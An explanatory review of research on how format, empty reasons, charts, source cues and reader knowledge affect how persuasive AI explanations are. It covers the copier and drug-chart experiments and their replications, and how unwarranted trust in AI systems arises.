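# How presentation, social cues and education affect the persuasiveness of AI explanations, and the risk of unwarranted trust

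## Persuasion, understanding and warranted trust

Explainable AI methods give people reasons for an AI system's outputs or show partly how the system produced them. A credit-scoring program might list the details of an application that lowered the score. An image classifier might highlight the part of a scan that led to its diagnosis. Large language models (LLMs), the text-producing models behind chatbots, can write a fluent paragraph supporting almost any answer, whether their own or another system's. The person who receives the explanation, called the explainee, usually cannot inspect the system directly, so the explanation is a large part of their evidence for judging it.

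Developers often justify AI explanations by saying that they build trust. But psychologists have long known that people are swayed by more than a message's content. Its layout, its length and the speaker's apparent expertise can also persuade them, to a degree that depends on what they already know. If the same is true of AI explanations, people may find an explanation convincing even when the system is unreliable. Recognizing these cases requires distinctions that people don't usually make when they talk about "trust".

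### What an explanation can change

An explanation can change a belief, as when a loan officer who was leaning towards approval reads that the applicant has missed payments and now leans towards refusal. It can also improve her understanding of the system, so that she can predict how the score would change if the applicant earned more. And it can help her tell the system's right outputs from its wrong ones, for instance by showing that the system has misread a typing error as a debt.

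Explanations that improve understanding do not always persuade people more. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Kozuch Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier study by Martens and colleagues, in which an LLM turned technical explanations into short stories. Readers tended to understand the AI's reasoning much better, but their level of agreement with its decisions did not change.

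An invented example shows how easily persuasion can be mistaken for help. An AI gives yes/no advice on 100 cases and is right on 80 of them. Without an explanation, people follow correct advice 70% of the time and wrong advice 40% of the time. They therefore get 68 cases right, 56 by following correct advice and 12 by rejecting wrong advice. Designers then try two explanations, A and B, and later repeat the trial with an AI that is right on only 40 cases.

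| Invented figures | Follow right advice | Follow wrong advice | Correct decisions, AI right on 80 | Correct decisions, AI right on 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 70% | 40% | 68 | 64 |
| Explanation A | 85% | 65% | 75 | 55 |
| Explanation B | 80% | 25% | 79 | 77 |

Explanation A persuades people to follow the AI's advice more often whatever its quality, while explanation B informs them, so they follow good advice more and bad advice less. Both appear to help with the good AI, and the difference shows only with the bad one, where A does harm and B still helps.

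More generally, let *p* be the share of cases on which the AI is right, *r* the rate at which people follow right advice and *w* the rate at which they follow wrong advice. The share of correct decisions is then *pr* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *w*). Explanation A raises *r* by 0.15 and *w* by 0.25, so it improves decisions only if 0.15*p* > 0.25(1 − *p*), that is, if the AI is right more than 62.5% of the time. Explanation B improves them at any value of *p*. The gap between *r* and *w* measures how well people tell right advice from wrong. It starts at 30 points, falls to 20 under A and rises to 55 under B. Explanation A therefore made people worse at telling right advice from wrong, even though it raised their score with the good AI by seven.

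The example assumes that people keep following the AI at the same rates when it gets worse. People who noticed more errors would presumably grow warier, so the figures fit best where mistakes are discovered late or never.

An experiment by Marusich and colleagues produced a result resembling explanation A. Each of 320 people recruited online judged 20 cases, either whether a student would pass a class or whether a person earned more than a set income. Everyone saw a prediction from the LLM GPT-4o, which was right roughly 70% of the time. Three-quarters of them also read its explanation, written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Neutral explanations made people follow the AI more often than the prediction alone did. The persuasive style had a similar effect that fell just short of statistical significance, and the extreme style seems to have been too strong to work as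 well. No style measurably changed how many decisions people got right. Reliance on wrong predictions rose as much as reliance on right ones, and in some cases more.

They had not planned that split in advance, so the result is more a hypothesis to test than a finding. The flat accuracy is also weaker evidence than it seems. If an AI is right 70% of the time and people become five percentage points more likely to follow its advice, whether right or wrong, they would make only two more correct decisions per hundred. An experiment of this size could easily miss that difference.

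### Faithful and plausible explanations

A faithful explanation correctly describes what produced the system's output. A plausible explanation seems convincing to the person receiving it, whether or not it is faithful. An explanation can be plausible with very little content. In some experiments, even placebic explanations, which have the form of a reason but add no information, have raised trust.

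*Explaining the Unexplainable* (Sadeghi, Pöttgen and colleagues, 2024), which calls faithfulness "genuineness", recalls a well-known case of a faithful explanation. An image classifier labelled pictures of wolves correctly, but the explanation revealed that it was responding to the snow in the background. People rightly trusted the classifier less once they knew this. An explanation that pointed to the animal's ears and muzzle would have been more plausible but false.

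A faithful explanation is of limited use to the explainee on its own, however. Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, argue that seeing a system's reasoning gives someone grounds for trust only if they understand how the system really reasons and that reasoning matches what they already expect good reasoning on the task to look like. A small decision tree, which reaches its answer through a short series of yes/no questions, is among the most transparent AI models. Yet a layperson who has no idea how a diagnosis should be made cannot tell a sensible tree from a foolish one. An explanation can also be accurate and easy to follow but address something the explainee has no reason to care about.

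An unfaithful explanation does not always leave people worse off. If an LLM shows a calculation to support its answer, a reader can check the calculation and catch a mistake, even if the model reached the answer another way. The reader then learns about that answer rather than the system, which may not help them judge the next case.

### Trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude, a willingness to depend on a system under uncertainty, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. Reliance is the behaviour of following the system's output, and overreliance is following it when it is wrong. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, take this division from human-factors research, the study of how people work with machines. Jacovi and colleagues use "reliance" in a philosophical sense, to mean depending on things that nobody thinks have intentions, such as a stool. Their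 usage does not apply to the experiments.

Stated trust and actual behaviour can differ. A nurse may distrust a system but follow it anyway because she has no time to check. Sadeghi and colleagues distinguish "perceived" from "demonstrated" trust and cite several studies suggesting that the two may not be correlated at all. In their own experiment, however, the two rose together. The 162 participants worked with a system whose predictions were random and wrong half the time. Those who also saw misleading explanations rated their trust in the system higher and more often adjusted their answers to match its predictions.

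Both kinds of measurement can mislead. A person who agrees with an AI may already have held the same view. Sadeghi and colleagues dealt with this by asking people for an answer first, then showing them the system's prediction and letting them keep or change their answer. Marusich and colleagues showed the prediction from the start, so their reliance figures include people who would have given that answer anyway. Biswas and Lin note that chat logs record what a user says next but give very little evidence of what the user believes.

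Jacovi and colleagues argue that trust exists only where a person sees a risk, so a questionnaire that asks people whether they trust a model on a trivial task does not measure trust. They applied this test to seven datasets that researchers commonly use to study explanations of language models. Only two or three involved tasks with enough effort and high enough stakes for the question of trust to mean much.

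### Warranted trust

Higher trust is an improvement only if the system deserves it. Jacovi and colleagues define warranted trust causally. They say that trust always concerns some contract, such as "the diagnosis will be correct" or "the score will not depend on race", and that a system is trustworthy to a contract if it is capable of keeping it. A person's trust is warranted if the system's capability causes the trust, so that changing the capability would change the trust, and unwarranted otherwise.

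Their example is a polished interface. Well-funded teams tend to build both better models and better-looking interfaces. But if a user trusts a model because of its interface, making the model worse would not reduce that trust. The trust is therefore unwarranted, even if the model happens to be excellent and never fails the user.

Lee and See (2004), writing about automation in general, use the term "calibrated trust", which Jacovi and colleagues report as meaning trust that matches a system's trustworthiness. Jacovi and colleagues treat it as much the same as warranted trust, but the two can differ. A user won over by a polished screen might by luck trust a good model exactly as much as it deserves. Because that trust came from the screen, the user might trust a worse model just as much if someone swapped it in.

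The causal definition suggests a test in which researchers measure people's trust, change the system's quality by handicapping it or substituting one that is always right, and measure trust again. The more their trust changes, the more of it was warranted. Swapping the good AI for the bad one in the invented example is a version of this test, measuring reliance instead of trust. Without an explanation, people follow the advice on 64 cases out of 100 when the AI is good and on 52 when it is bad. With explanation A the figures are 81 and 73, and with explanation B they are 69 and 47. So explanation A makes people less responsive to the system's quality than no explanation does. Few experiments vary the system's quality this way, and Jacovi and colleagues described methods for telling warranted from unwarranted trust as underdeveloped.

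### The elaboration likelihood model

The most influential explanation in persuasion research for why an explanation might work like A is the elaboration likelihood model. The social psychologists Petty and Cacioppo (1986) set it out in *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* to make sense of a confusing literature. For example, attributing a message to an expert made it more persuasive in some studies, made no difference in others, and backfired in a few.

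In this theory, "elaboration" means thinking carefully about the information that bears on an issue, by relating each argument to what one already knows and judging its merits. The theory assumes that people want to hold correct attitudes but cannot examine every message that reaches them. How thoroughly they examine a message depends on their motivation and ability. Motivation is higher when the issue affects them personally, and in people with a strong need for cognition, a measurable tendency to seek out and enjoy effortful thinking. Ability depends on whether the message is comprehensible, whether the person is distracted, and how much they know about the topic.

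When people are both motivated and able to think carefully about a message, they weigh its arguments, and how far they are persuaded depends on how strong those arguments are. Petty and Cacioppo call this the central route. When motivation or ability is low, people follow the peripheral route, relying less on the arguments and more on cues. A cue is something that can change an attitude without scrutiny of the arguments, such as the speaker's credentials or the number of reasons given. The two routes are the ends of a continuum, and most persuasion falls between them.

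Low ability alone is enough to push people towards cues. Someone facing a frightening diagnosis may want to evaluate an AI's explanation of it but have to judge it by whether it sounds like a doctor's. Careful thought can also be biased. Petty and Cacioppo contrast a couple comparing mortgages, who have no stake in which bank they choose, with parents deciding whether their children are delinquents, who may think just as hard but mostly in favour of one conclusion. They also expect attitudes formed by weighing arguments to last longer and guide behaviour better than those based on cues.

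The theory predicts that format, source and the reader's education all affect how persuasive an AI explanation is. A dense technical layout makes the reasons harder to weigh than a clear one does, and may also impress the reader. A respected hospital's name should have the most influence on readers who cannot judge the medicine. Education in the subject should protect people against poor reasons, unless it only makes them better at defending what they already think.

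The evidence for the core claim is reasonably good. Simply Psychology's *Elaboration Likelihood Model* reports that a 2015 meta-analysis by Carpenter, covering 134 effects, broadly confirmed the central prediction. It also records the criticism that the theory is flexible enough to be hard to falsify, which matters especially for AI explanations.

### Cue or argument?

This flexibility arises because the same feature can serve as either a cue or an argument. Petty and Cacioppo illustrate this with an imaginary cigarette advertisement in which a couple ride through mountain scenery above a list of twenty reasons to buy the brand. An older smoker worried about tar may read the reasons as arguments, while a teenage non-smoker may notice only that there are a lot of them. The scenery is a pleasant backdrop for most people, but it is informative to a teenage smoker who cares about the brand's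 image.

The same is true of charts and citations in an AI explanation. A chart is evidence to someone who reads the axes, but may just look scientific to anyone else. A citation is evidence to the reader who opens it. Biswas and Lin examined answers from public collections of chatbot conversations that contained a checkable claim or recommendation. Of these answers, 31.9% invoked research, reports, experts or some other authority, and 1.33% included an explicit web address. Some links may have been lost when the conversations were saved, but these figures suggest that most appeals to authority came without a link the reader could open.

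If researchers can decide after seeing the results that a chart was a cue, any result fits the theory. They can avoid this by varying the quality of the arguments and seeing whether people notice. Petty, Wells and Brock did this in 1976 and found that distracting people made weak arguments more persuasive and strong ones less so, as expected if distraction stops people from weighing reasons. Experiments with AI explanations can do the same by comparing cases where the advice is right with cases where it is wrong.

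Kruglanski and Thompson (1999), in *Persuasion by a Single Route*, take the objection further and deny that there are two processes. In their view, cues and arguments are both evidence, and people reason from both in the same if-then fashion. Suppose a Dr Smith says that the refrigerant freon destroys the ozone layer and should be banned. One listener reasons that whatever destroys the ozone layer should be banned, and another that Dr Smith is an expert and experts are right. On this account, messages differ in how long, complicated and relevant their evidence is, and both credentials and arguments can be long or short. Kruglanski and Thompson admit that "veritable mountains" of published findings seem to contradict them, and they reinterpret those findings.

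The dispute matters less for predicting what people will do than for deciding whether they have made a mistake. On either account, a hurried or ill-equipped reader relies on whatever is easiest to process. Deferring to authority is often the best inference available to a layperson, although the term "peripheral route" makes it sound like a lapse. Jacovi and colleagues count a doctor's long record of correct diagnoses as a proper basis for trust, even for a patient who understands none of the medicine. Their causal test can also be applied to cues, by considering whether a cue would have looked different if the system were worse. An honestly published error rate would have, but a phrase like "according to experts" probably would not, since an LLM can attach it to a wrong answer as easily as to a right one.

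## Explanations that carry no information

Popular books on influence treat the word "because" as persuasive even when no real reason follows it. This claim rests mostly on an experiment that three psychologists ran at a photocopier in the 1970s, and its results are weaker than its fame suggests. If the books are right, a developer could make any system more convincing by adding sentences that look like reasons but state nothing new.

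### The copier experiment

*The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978) argued that people often act out of habit in familiar situations, without attending to what the other person says. To test this, an experimenter in a New York university library approached 120 people just before they put money in the copier and asked to use it first. Some people heard only the request. Others also heard a real reason, "because I'm in a rush". The rest heard a placebic reason, "because I have to make copies", which adds no information because everyone at a copier has to make copies.

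People who weigh the words should treat an empty reason as no reason at all, while people who follow a rule of thumb, such as agreeing to any favour that comes with a reason, should treat it like a real one. Langer and colleagues expected people to follow the rule of thumb when the favour was small and to think about the reason when it was large. They counted a favour as small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and as large if the experimenter had more.

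| Share who agreed | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small favour | 60% (9 of 15) | 93% (14 of 15) | 94% (15 of 16) |
| Large favour | 24% (6 of 25) | 24% (6 of 25) | 42% (10 of 24) |

The empty reason worked as well as the real one for small favours but made no difference for large ones, where even the real reason's advantage fell just short of statistical significance.

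Many later writers overlooked the second row. In Language Log's *Generalization and truth* (2009), the linguist Mark Liberman criticizes the psychologist Daniel Kahneman for writing that people at the copier rejected requests without a reason and accepted almost anything that looked like an explanation. Half of the people who heard the empty reason actually refused, rising to about three-quarters when the favour was large.

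The result in the first row is not very secure either, because it depends on five more people saying yes in one group of 15 than in the other. In *Mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness*, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2024) puts the standard error of that 33-point difference at 14 points. The standard error measures how far chance might move the difference, and at 14 points the result is only just statistically significant by the usual threshold. If one person in each group had answered the other way, the difference would have been 20 points with a standard error of 15.

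The evidence for a difference between small and large favours is weaker still. The empty reason added 33 points for small favours and nothing for large ones, but Gelman calculates a standard error of 19 points for that gap, too large to establish that the effect disappears when more is at stake. He also pools the small and large favours, which shrinks the advantage of the empty reason to 12.5 points with a standard error of 11. Pooling is a fair reply to business writers who call "because" a magic word, but it is less fair to Langer and colleagues, who had predicted that small and large favours would give different results.

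The design had other problems. One of the two experimenters knew the hypotheses. The size of the favour depended partly on how many pages people had brought, so people in the top row tended to have longer copying jobs than those in the bottom row, and may have differed in other ways too. Liberman adds that the bare request was shorter than the others, and that people may have granted the request with the empty reason out of pity or bemusement at its silliness, which would mean they noticed that the reason was empty.

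A second experiment in the same paper suggests that a request has to take a familiar form to be persuasive. Langer and colleagues posted a pointless questionnaire to 40 doctors and to 40 people picked at random from the Manhattan telephone directory. Among the doctors, 55% returned it when the covering letter took a form the researchers considered normal, such as a signed request, and 32% when it did not. Among the people from the directory, the figures were 20% and 37%. The researchers concluded that their sense of what looks normal was correct only for people like themselves. This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the results.

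### Attempts to repeat it

Folkes (1985), in *Mindlessness or Mindfulness*, ran the copier experiment again with reasons that gave different impressions of the person asking. People were less willing to give way to someone who said "because I don't want to wait" than to someone who said "because I feel really sick". Both requests contain the word "because", so people must have taken in what came after it. Two further copier studies, with 42 and 96 people, did not reproduce the original result.

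Folkes's comparison shows that people notice bad reasons, but not that empty ones have no effect. A listener who hears "I don't want to wait" learns that the speaker is impatient, and a rude reason could work worse than no reason even if an empty one works better. According to Gelman, Langer and colleagues replied that people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not. Gelman points out that this is a much weaker claim than most readers took from their paper. It is also hard to test unless someone can predict when people will be mindless.

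Heino, Knittle and colleagues (2018), in *Simple and rationale-providing SMS reminders to promote accelerometer use*, knew of only one published direct replication of Langer and colleagues' study, by Key and colleagues. It found that the empty reason was more effective than no reason by 0.67 standard deviations, almost as much as the real reason was, although Key and colleagues had excluded 34 of their 163 participants. Looser replications produced smaller effects, roughly 0.15 to 0.43 standard deviations. In one of them, reasons helped slightly more with requests that people perceived as large than with small ones, the opposite of what Langer and colleagues had predicted. When Heino and colleagues pooled Folkes's various reasons, the effect was almost exactly zero.

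They also ran their own larger trial, sending daily text messages to 280 Finnish vocational students who had agreed to wear a motion sensor for a week. About half got a plain reminder, and the rest got one that opened with a thin reason, such as "Because your participation is precious". Both groups wore the sensor for about the same time, and the trial was large enough to rule out effects much above 0.3 standard deviations. But the students had already agreed to take part and may not have read the messages, so the reasons had little chance to affect how long they wore the sensor.

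### An empty reason in an app

In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) applied the test to an algorithm's advice instead of a stranger's request. Thirty people in a laboratory used a mock-up nutrition app to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight. The app recommended a salad for lunch. In the scenario, she liked salad least and would rather eat something else, as long as this did not affect the result too much.

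Ten participants saw no explanations. Ten saw placebic ones, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm". The other ten saw real ones, which mentioned calories and nutritional values and stated how certain the system was about its recommendation.

None of the ten people who received no explanation chose the salad, and all ten cited the mother's dislike of it. Four of the ten who read placebic explanations chose it, as did four of the ten who read real ones. The median response to "I trust the algorithm and its recommendations" also rose, from 3 on a five-point scale with no explanation to 4 with a placebic one and 5 with a real one. Eight of the ten people who read placebic explanations agreed that they had understood how the app processed the data, although the text had told them almost nothing about the processing. Six agreed after real explanations and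 two after none.

Ten people per group are enough to suggest that an effect is worth testing, but not much more. If the explanations had done nothing, a difference as large as zero versus four people would still occur about 9% of the time. The equal counts of four in the other two groups don't show that empty and real explanations work equally well, since the true rates could easily differ by 30 points in either direction. Eiband and colleagues recognized this and described their results without testing them for significance. Everyone in their sample had an IT background, so it is hard to say how others would respond. The task, choosing lunch for a fictional person, also carried little risk.

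The wording of the placebic text is a bigger problem. Participants were promised "the best result with the recommendation since it was calculated by the algorithm". The "since" clause is empty, but the promise before it bears on a question that the scenario left open, whether skipping the salad would matter much for the mother. The four people who chose the salad said that they wanted the best possible result for her, so they may well have been responding to the promise instead of the form of a reason. A fourth group that read the promise without the "since" clause would have helped to separate the two. Three others in the placebic group did notice the lack of information, and said that they had too little to overrule the mother's preference.

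### Explanations that fail to persuade

People who have already made up their minds may be harder to persuade. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023) asked 80 people to judge whether each of ten old Eurovision Song Contest entries had come first or last. They then showed everyone predictions from a supposed AI, rigged to be right half of the time, and let them change their answers. Half also read what the researchers call "bogus" explanations. ChatGPT wrote each one around a line of the lyrics that the researchers had picked at random, so it sounded reasonable but had nothing to do with how the prediction was made.

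Seven of the 40 people who read explanations switched to the AI's answer at least once, compared with ten of the 40 who read none. This difference is so small that it could easily be chance. On average, both groups switched only 8% of the time when the AI disagreed with them. The group with explanations had also happened to do better before seeing any, getting 70% of the songs right against 63%, so its members had less reason to change their answers. They rated the AI as slightly more trustworthy than the other group did, but both groups gave it low ratings and only 31 people filled in that questionnaire.

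Asking people to answer first cannot fully explain why so few switched, because Sadeghi and colleagues used the same procedure and their misleading explanations did pull people towards random predictions. The Eurovision participants may have trusted their own judgement of the music more than an AI that had supposedly been given only the artist, the country and the lyrics. Of the 23 who commented on the explanations, five called them plausible but said the AI had too little information.

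An explanation can also make a system look worse than it is. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) showed 60 students 40 pictures of cats and dogs, with labels from a simulated classifier that was right either 70% or 95% of the time. Some students also saw red boxes around the parts of each picture that had supposedly decided the label. The boxes covered features such as the eyes and ears for one group, and mostly background or nondescript fur for another.

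Students who saw the irrelevant boxes underestimated the classifier's accuracy, even though they could see whether each label was right. The sensible boxes did not make the classifier seem more accurate than no boxes did. Nourani and colleagues measured perceived accuracy, which is not the same as trust or reliance. A box around some grass also does carry information, because it suggests that the classifier is looking at the wrong thing. If a real classifier did depend on the grass, as the wolf classifier depended on snow, users would be right to worry about how it would do on other pictures.

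*How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* likewise found that explanations could lower trust but not raise it.

The 2019 experiment used classifiers with accuracies of 97%, 76% and 3%. Explanations lowered self-reported trust in the 97% classifier. For the 76% classifier, only explanations that poorly matched how it worked lowered trust. People distrusted the 3% classifier whatever explanation they saw.

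### The robot that gave reasons

Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, modelled their wording on the copier experiment. They recruited 240 people online to follow a guide robot through a simulated office. The robot first led them on an obviously pointless detour. An emergency then began, and a crowd ran one way while the robot pointed the other. The robot also displayed one of four messages, each shown to about 60 people.

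When the robot only invited people to follow it, 22% did. Adding "because I am a robot" brought the figure to 25%, "because I am an emergency robot" to 32%, and "because I know the closest exit" to 44%. In an earlier experiment without any message, 12% followed it.

As at the copier, the empty reason should be compared with the bare invitation, and a gain of three points in groups of 60 is indistinguishable from zero. The robot drew about twice the 12% who followed it in the earlier experiment, but those people had received neither an invitation nor a reason, so the increase can't be credited to the reason alone. Only the message about the closest exit clearly drew more followers than the bare invitation. It was misleading, since the two exits were equally far away, but people had no way to check. In a second experiment, a much longer message with more reasons persuaded no more people than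 a short one and delayed them by about seven seconds.

### When an empty reason might work

Langer and colleagues proposed that empty reasons persuade people when the stakes are low, but the evidence for this is thin. It comes mainly from the two rows of the copier table, and one later replication tended in the opposite direction. The elaboration likelihood model does not settle the question, because high stakes motivate people to think but an emergency may leave them no time. Nayyar and colleagues expect empty reasons to have more influence in a real evacuation than in their simulation. They had planned experiments with physical robots but postponed them because of the COVID-19 pandemic.

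Explanations that carry no information also seem to persuade more easily when people have little prior opinion. Few people at a copier have a settled view on whether a stranger should go first, whereas the Eurovision participants had just committed themselves to an answer. But these experiments differ in many other ways, and none deliberately varied how strong people's opinions were. In the nutrition app, four people chose the salad despite knowing that the mother disliked it, so a mild objection is not always enough to stop people from being persuaded.

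There is better evidence that an explanation fails when it visibly clashes with the case, since Nourani and colleagues varied this directly. An empty reason avoids this problem because it contains nothing that could clash. People can also miss a mismatch in an explanation with content if spotting it takes some thought. Spillner and colleagues told participants that the AI worked only from the artist's name, the country and the lyrics, yet none of them remarked on it when some of the Eurovision explanations praised the singer's delivery.

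## Charts, scientific images and graph literacy

AI explanations often come with charts. A chart that only repeats two numbers from the text seems to add as little information as "because I have to make copies" adds to a request to use a copier, yet it may still make the text more convincing. It might do this by looking scientific, which would increase trust in a bad system as much as in a good one. Or it might help people understand the numbers, which would give them a better basis for their judgement. An experiment that measures only persuasion cannot show which of these happened.

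### The redundant drug chart

The best-known evidence that charts persuade by looking scientific comes from *Blinded with Science* (2014), by Aner Tal and Brian Wansink of Cornell University's Food and Brand Lab. In their first experiment, people recruited online read about a new drug that cut the share of people catching a cold from 87% to 47%. Some also saw a bar chart of those two figures. Of the 31 people who had only the text, 21 (68%) said the drug really reduced illness, compared with 28 of the 29 (97%) who also had the chart. The standard error of that 29-point difference is about 9 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance alone. In Cornell's announcement of the result, which Newswise carried as *Blinded by non-science*, Tal warned that anything that looks scientific can make information more convincing.

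The second experiment, with 56 students, used a weaker drug that cut the share from 83% to 63%. Students who saw no chart read an extra sentence repeating the two figures, so that both groups saw them twice. The chart still made people more confident in the drug. Lab Online's *Sometimes a graph is just a graph* reports that the most confident students were those who saw the chart and said they believed in science. A third experiment used the drug's chemical formula instead of a chart. FoodNavigator's *Blinded by science?* (2014) reports that people who saw the formula expected the drug to work for 5.9 hours, while those who read a description of it in words expected 3.8.

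Tal and Wansink argued that charts and formulas persuade people who associate them with science, and that the chart had not improved the students' understanding. About half an hour after the students read about the drug, they were asked by what percentage it reduced illness. Those who had seen the chart did about as well as those who hadn't.

Dragicevic and Jansen (2017), in *Blinded with Science or Informed by Charts?*, considered this weak evidence. The right answer, 20, was one of only three numbers in the text and the only round one, so a student could remember it without understanding how well the drug worked. The question also came long after the students had judged the drug. And the experiment was so small that, by their calculation, the chart could have done anything from lowering the share of right answers by 17 percentage points to raising it by 30.

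The chart added no information, but it could have made the information easier to use. A person reading the text has to hold two numbers in mind and compare them, whereas the bars show the comparison at a glance. Many experts on data visualization advise against charts with so few numbers, but Dragicevic and Jansen found no experiments supporting that advice. In one of the most relevant studies, by Spence, people compared two quantities about as accurately from a table as from a bar chart, but faster with the chart.

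### Four attempts to repeat the result

Dragicevic and Jansen repeated both chart experiments with a better test of understanding. After judging the drug, participants moved to a new page, where they had to assume that the figures were accurate and imagine 20 people who would all catch a cold without the drug. They then estimated how many would still catch one with it. If the drug cuts the share of people who catch a cold from 87% to 47%, the answer is 47/87 of the 20, or about 11. That number appears nowhere in the text, so participants cannot answer by repeating what they have read. Because they have to accept the figures for this question, participants who doubt the drug can still answer correctly.

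To score an answer, the researchers converted it to a probability *p*, then to log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), and measured its distance from the log-odds of the true value, which are 0.16. An answer of 11 out of 20 gives log-odds of 0.20, so the error is 0.04. An answer of 5 gives log-odds of −1.10 and an error of 1.26. This scale gives more weight to mistakes near 0% and 100%, where a few percentage points can mean a very different risk. The last column of the table divides the average error of people who saw the chart by that of people who didn't, so a ratio below 1 suggests that the chart helped.

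| Experiment | People | Effect of the chart on belief in the drug | Error ratio, with 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: strong drug, numbers in words | 123, international | No gain | 0.65 (0.44 to 0.98) |
| 2: weaker drug, numerals repeated | 164, international | No gain | 0.91 (0.63 to 1.35) |
| 3: as 2, with a clearer test | 176, international | No gain | 0.78 (0.55 to 1.08) |
| 4: as 3, in the United States | 160, American | Lower belief | 0.97 (0.69 to 1.42) |

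In the first experiment, people who saw the chart made errors about a third smaller, but they were no more convinced that the drug worked. The share who said it reduced illness was 87% with the chart and 90% without it. That left little room for the chart to raise belief, but it also did not raise people's ratings of the drug's effectiveness on a scale from 1 to 9. Better understanding need not make people more optimistic, since those without the chart had misjudged the drug in both directions. The average answer to the question about 20 people was almost the same in both groups, at 9.2 without the chart and 9.1 with it.

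The paragraph in that experiment gave its numbers in words, as Tal and Wansink's had, which may have given the chart an unfair advantage. The second experiment copied Tal and Wansink's other design, in which the text-only group also saw the numbers as numerals. The chart's benefit to understanding nearly disappeared, and the chart again had no persuasive effect. But many of the wrong answers looked as if people had entered the number who would stay well instead of the number who would fall ill.

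In their third experiment, Dragicevic and Jansen nearly eliminated the mirror-image answers by having people move a slider that turned figures in a row of 20 red to show who was sick. Errors were 22% smaller with the chart, but the confidence interval includes no difference. Belief in the drug was much the same as before.

The earlier participants came from many countries, so the fourth experiment tested whether Americans would react differently. It recruited them through Mechanical Turk, the online marketplace Tal and Wansink had used for their first experiment. This time the chart made people less confident in the drug. If it worked by looking scientific, it should have persuaded people more when they believed in science, but it didn't. Dragicevic and Jansen wondered whether a bar labelled "Control" had reminded people that the figures came from a clinical trial and needed caution. They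 wrote to some participants to ask about their answers, but only three who had seen the chart replied, and none mentioned the label.

Across all 623 people, the chart probably improved understanding a little and very probably reduced persuasion. The gain in understanding comes largely from the first experiment and may not apply to texts that write their numbers as numerals. The failure to find a persuasive gain is more secure because it occurred in all four experiments, but its cause is still unknown. The biggest difference from the original study was in responses to the text alone. In the second design, people who saw only the text rated their belief in the drug at about 4.7 out of 9 in Tal and Wansink's experiment and at 6.5 in the first replication.

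These results do not rule out that some charts persuade by looking scientific. Dragicevic and Jansen suggest testing for this by measuring a chart's effects on persuasion and understanding in standard deviations and comparing them. If persuasion rises much more than understanding, people are probably responding to something besides the numbers.

### Misconduct findings against Wansink

Cornell reviewed Wansink's work in 2017 and concluded that he had handled and analysed some data inappropriately but had not committed scientific misconduct, according to The Cornell Daily Sun's *Cornell Prof. Brian Wansink Resigns After Academic Misconduct Investigation* (2018). After a later investigation, the university announced in September 2018 that he had committed academic misconduct, including misreporting data, using problematic statistics and failing to preserve results properly. Wansink resigned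 but denied any fraud or intentional misreporting, according to The Cornell Daily Sun's *Former Professor Wansink Clarifies University Investigation* (2018). By then journals had retracted 13 of his papers and corrected at least 15, according to FoodNavigator's *Cornell finds food researcher Brian Wansink guilty of academic misconduct* (2018). In November, WXXI News reported that the findings included data falsification and that Cornell was investigating whether the misconduct extended to federally funded research (*Cornell finds laboratory head falsified data*, 2018).

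It is unclear whether any of this affected the chart paper. Cornell's findings concerned Wansink, and the paper's lead author was Tal. FORRT's *Blinded with science*, an entry in a public catalogue of replications, lists the failed replication and mentions no retraction. The misconduct is a reason for caution about all the laboratory's work, but the four replications are more direct evidence about this claim.

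### Brain images and contested facts

Tal also applied his argument to the courtroom in *Looks Like Science, Must Be True* (The Jury Expert, 2015). He asked readers to imagine an expert using brain scans to persuade a jury that a defendant is mentally ill, and argued that such images give evidence a "scientific halo".

In the classic experiments on scientific images, reported in *Seeing Is Believing*, McCabe and Castel (2008) gave students short invented articles about brain research that contained flawed reasoning. One article claimed that watching television improves mathematical ability because both activities involve the same part of the brain. Students rated the reasoning more highly when the article came with a brain image than when it came with a bar chart or no picture.

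This effect also replicated poorly. In *On the (Non)Persuasive Power of a Brain Image*, Michael and colleagues (2013) ran ten replications with nearly 2,000 people. After combining their results with the original data, they concluded that a brain image has little or no influence. They tested only pictures, so their result does not settle whether neuroscience wording can make a poor explanation more convincing.

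Charts do seem able to change beliefs when they show more than text can. In *The Roles of Information Deficits and Identity Threat in the Prevalence of Misperceptions*, Nyhan and Reifler (2019) tested corrections of false beliefs about politically contested facts, such as whether global temperatures had risen. Charts reduced these false beliefs, and in the temperature experiment a chart worked better than a text making the same point. This advantage is not evidence that people were deferring to the chart's scientific look, because a line through many years of readings lets people see the size and steadiness of a trend, which a sentence can only summarize.

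The audience's existing views may matter too. Dragicevic and Jansen describe an experiment by Pandey and colleagues in which charts were more persuasive than tables for people with neutral or favourable views, while tables were more persuasive for people who already disagreed. Pandey and colleagues could not tell whether the charts worked by conveying more information or by their appearance. In the fourth drug experiment, the chart similarly did relatively worse among people who doubted that any large company could develop such a drug.

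### Graph literacy

People can only learn from a chart if they can read it. Researchers often divide graph literacy into three levels, following Curcio (1987). Reading the data means finding a value on the chart, reading between the data means comparing values, and reading beyond the data means inferring something the chart does not show.

*Measuring Real-World Understanding of Patterns in Data Graphics* (Rice, Bell and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 3,176 American adults that included examples of reading the data and reading between the data. People saw a chart of the living arrangements of older Americans, grouped by age and sex. One question asked what percentage of men aged 80 to 89 lived with others in households, which requires reading the data. Another asked whether the chart supported the statement that the share of people in nursing homes or similar accommodation increases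 with age, which requires reading between the data. The survey did not ask people to read beyond the data, for example by estimating how many men in their sixties, an age group missing from the chart, live alone.

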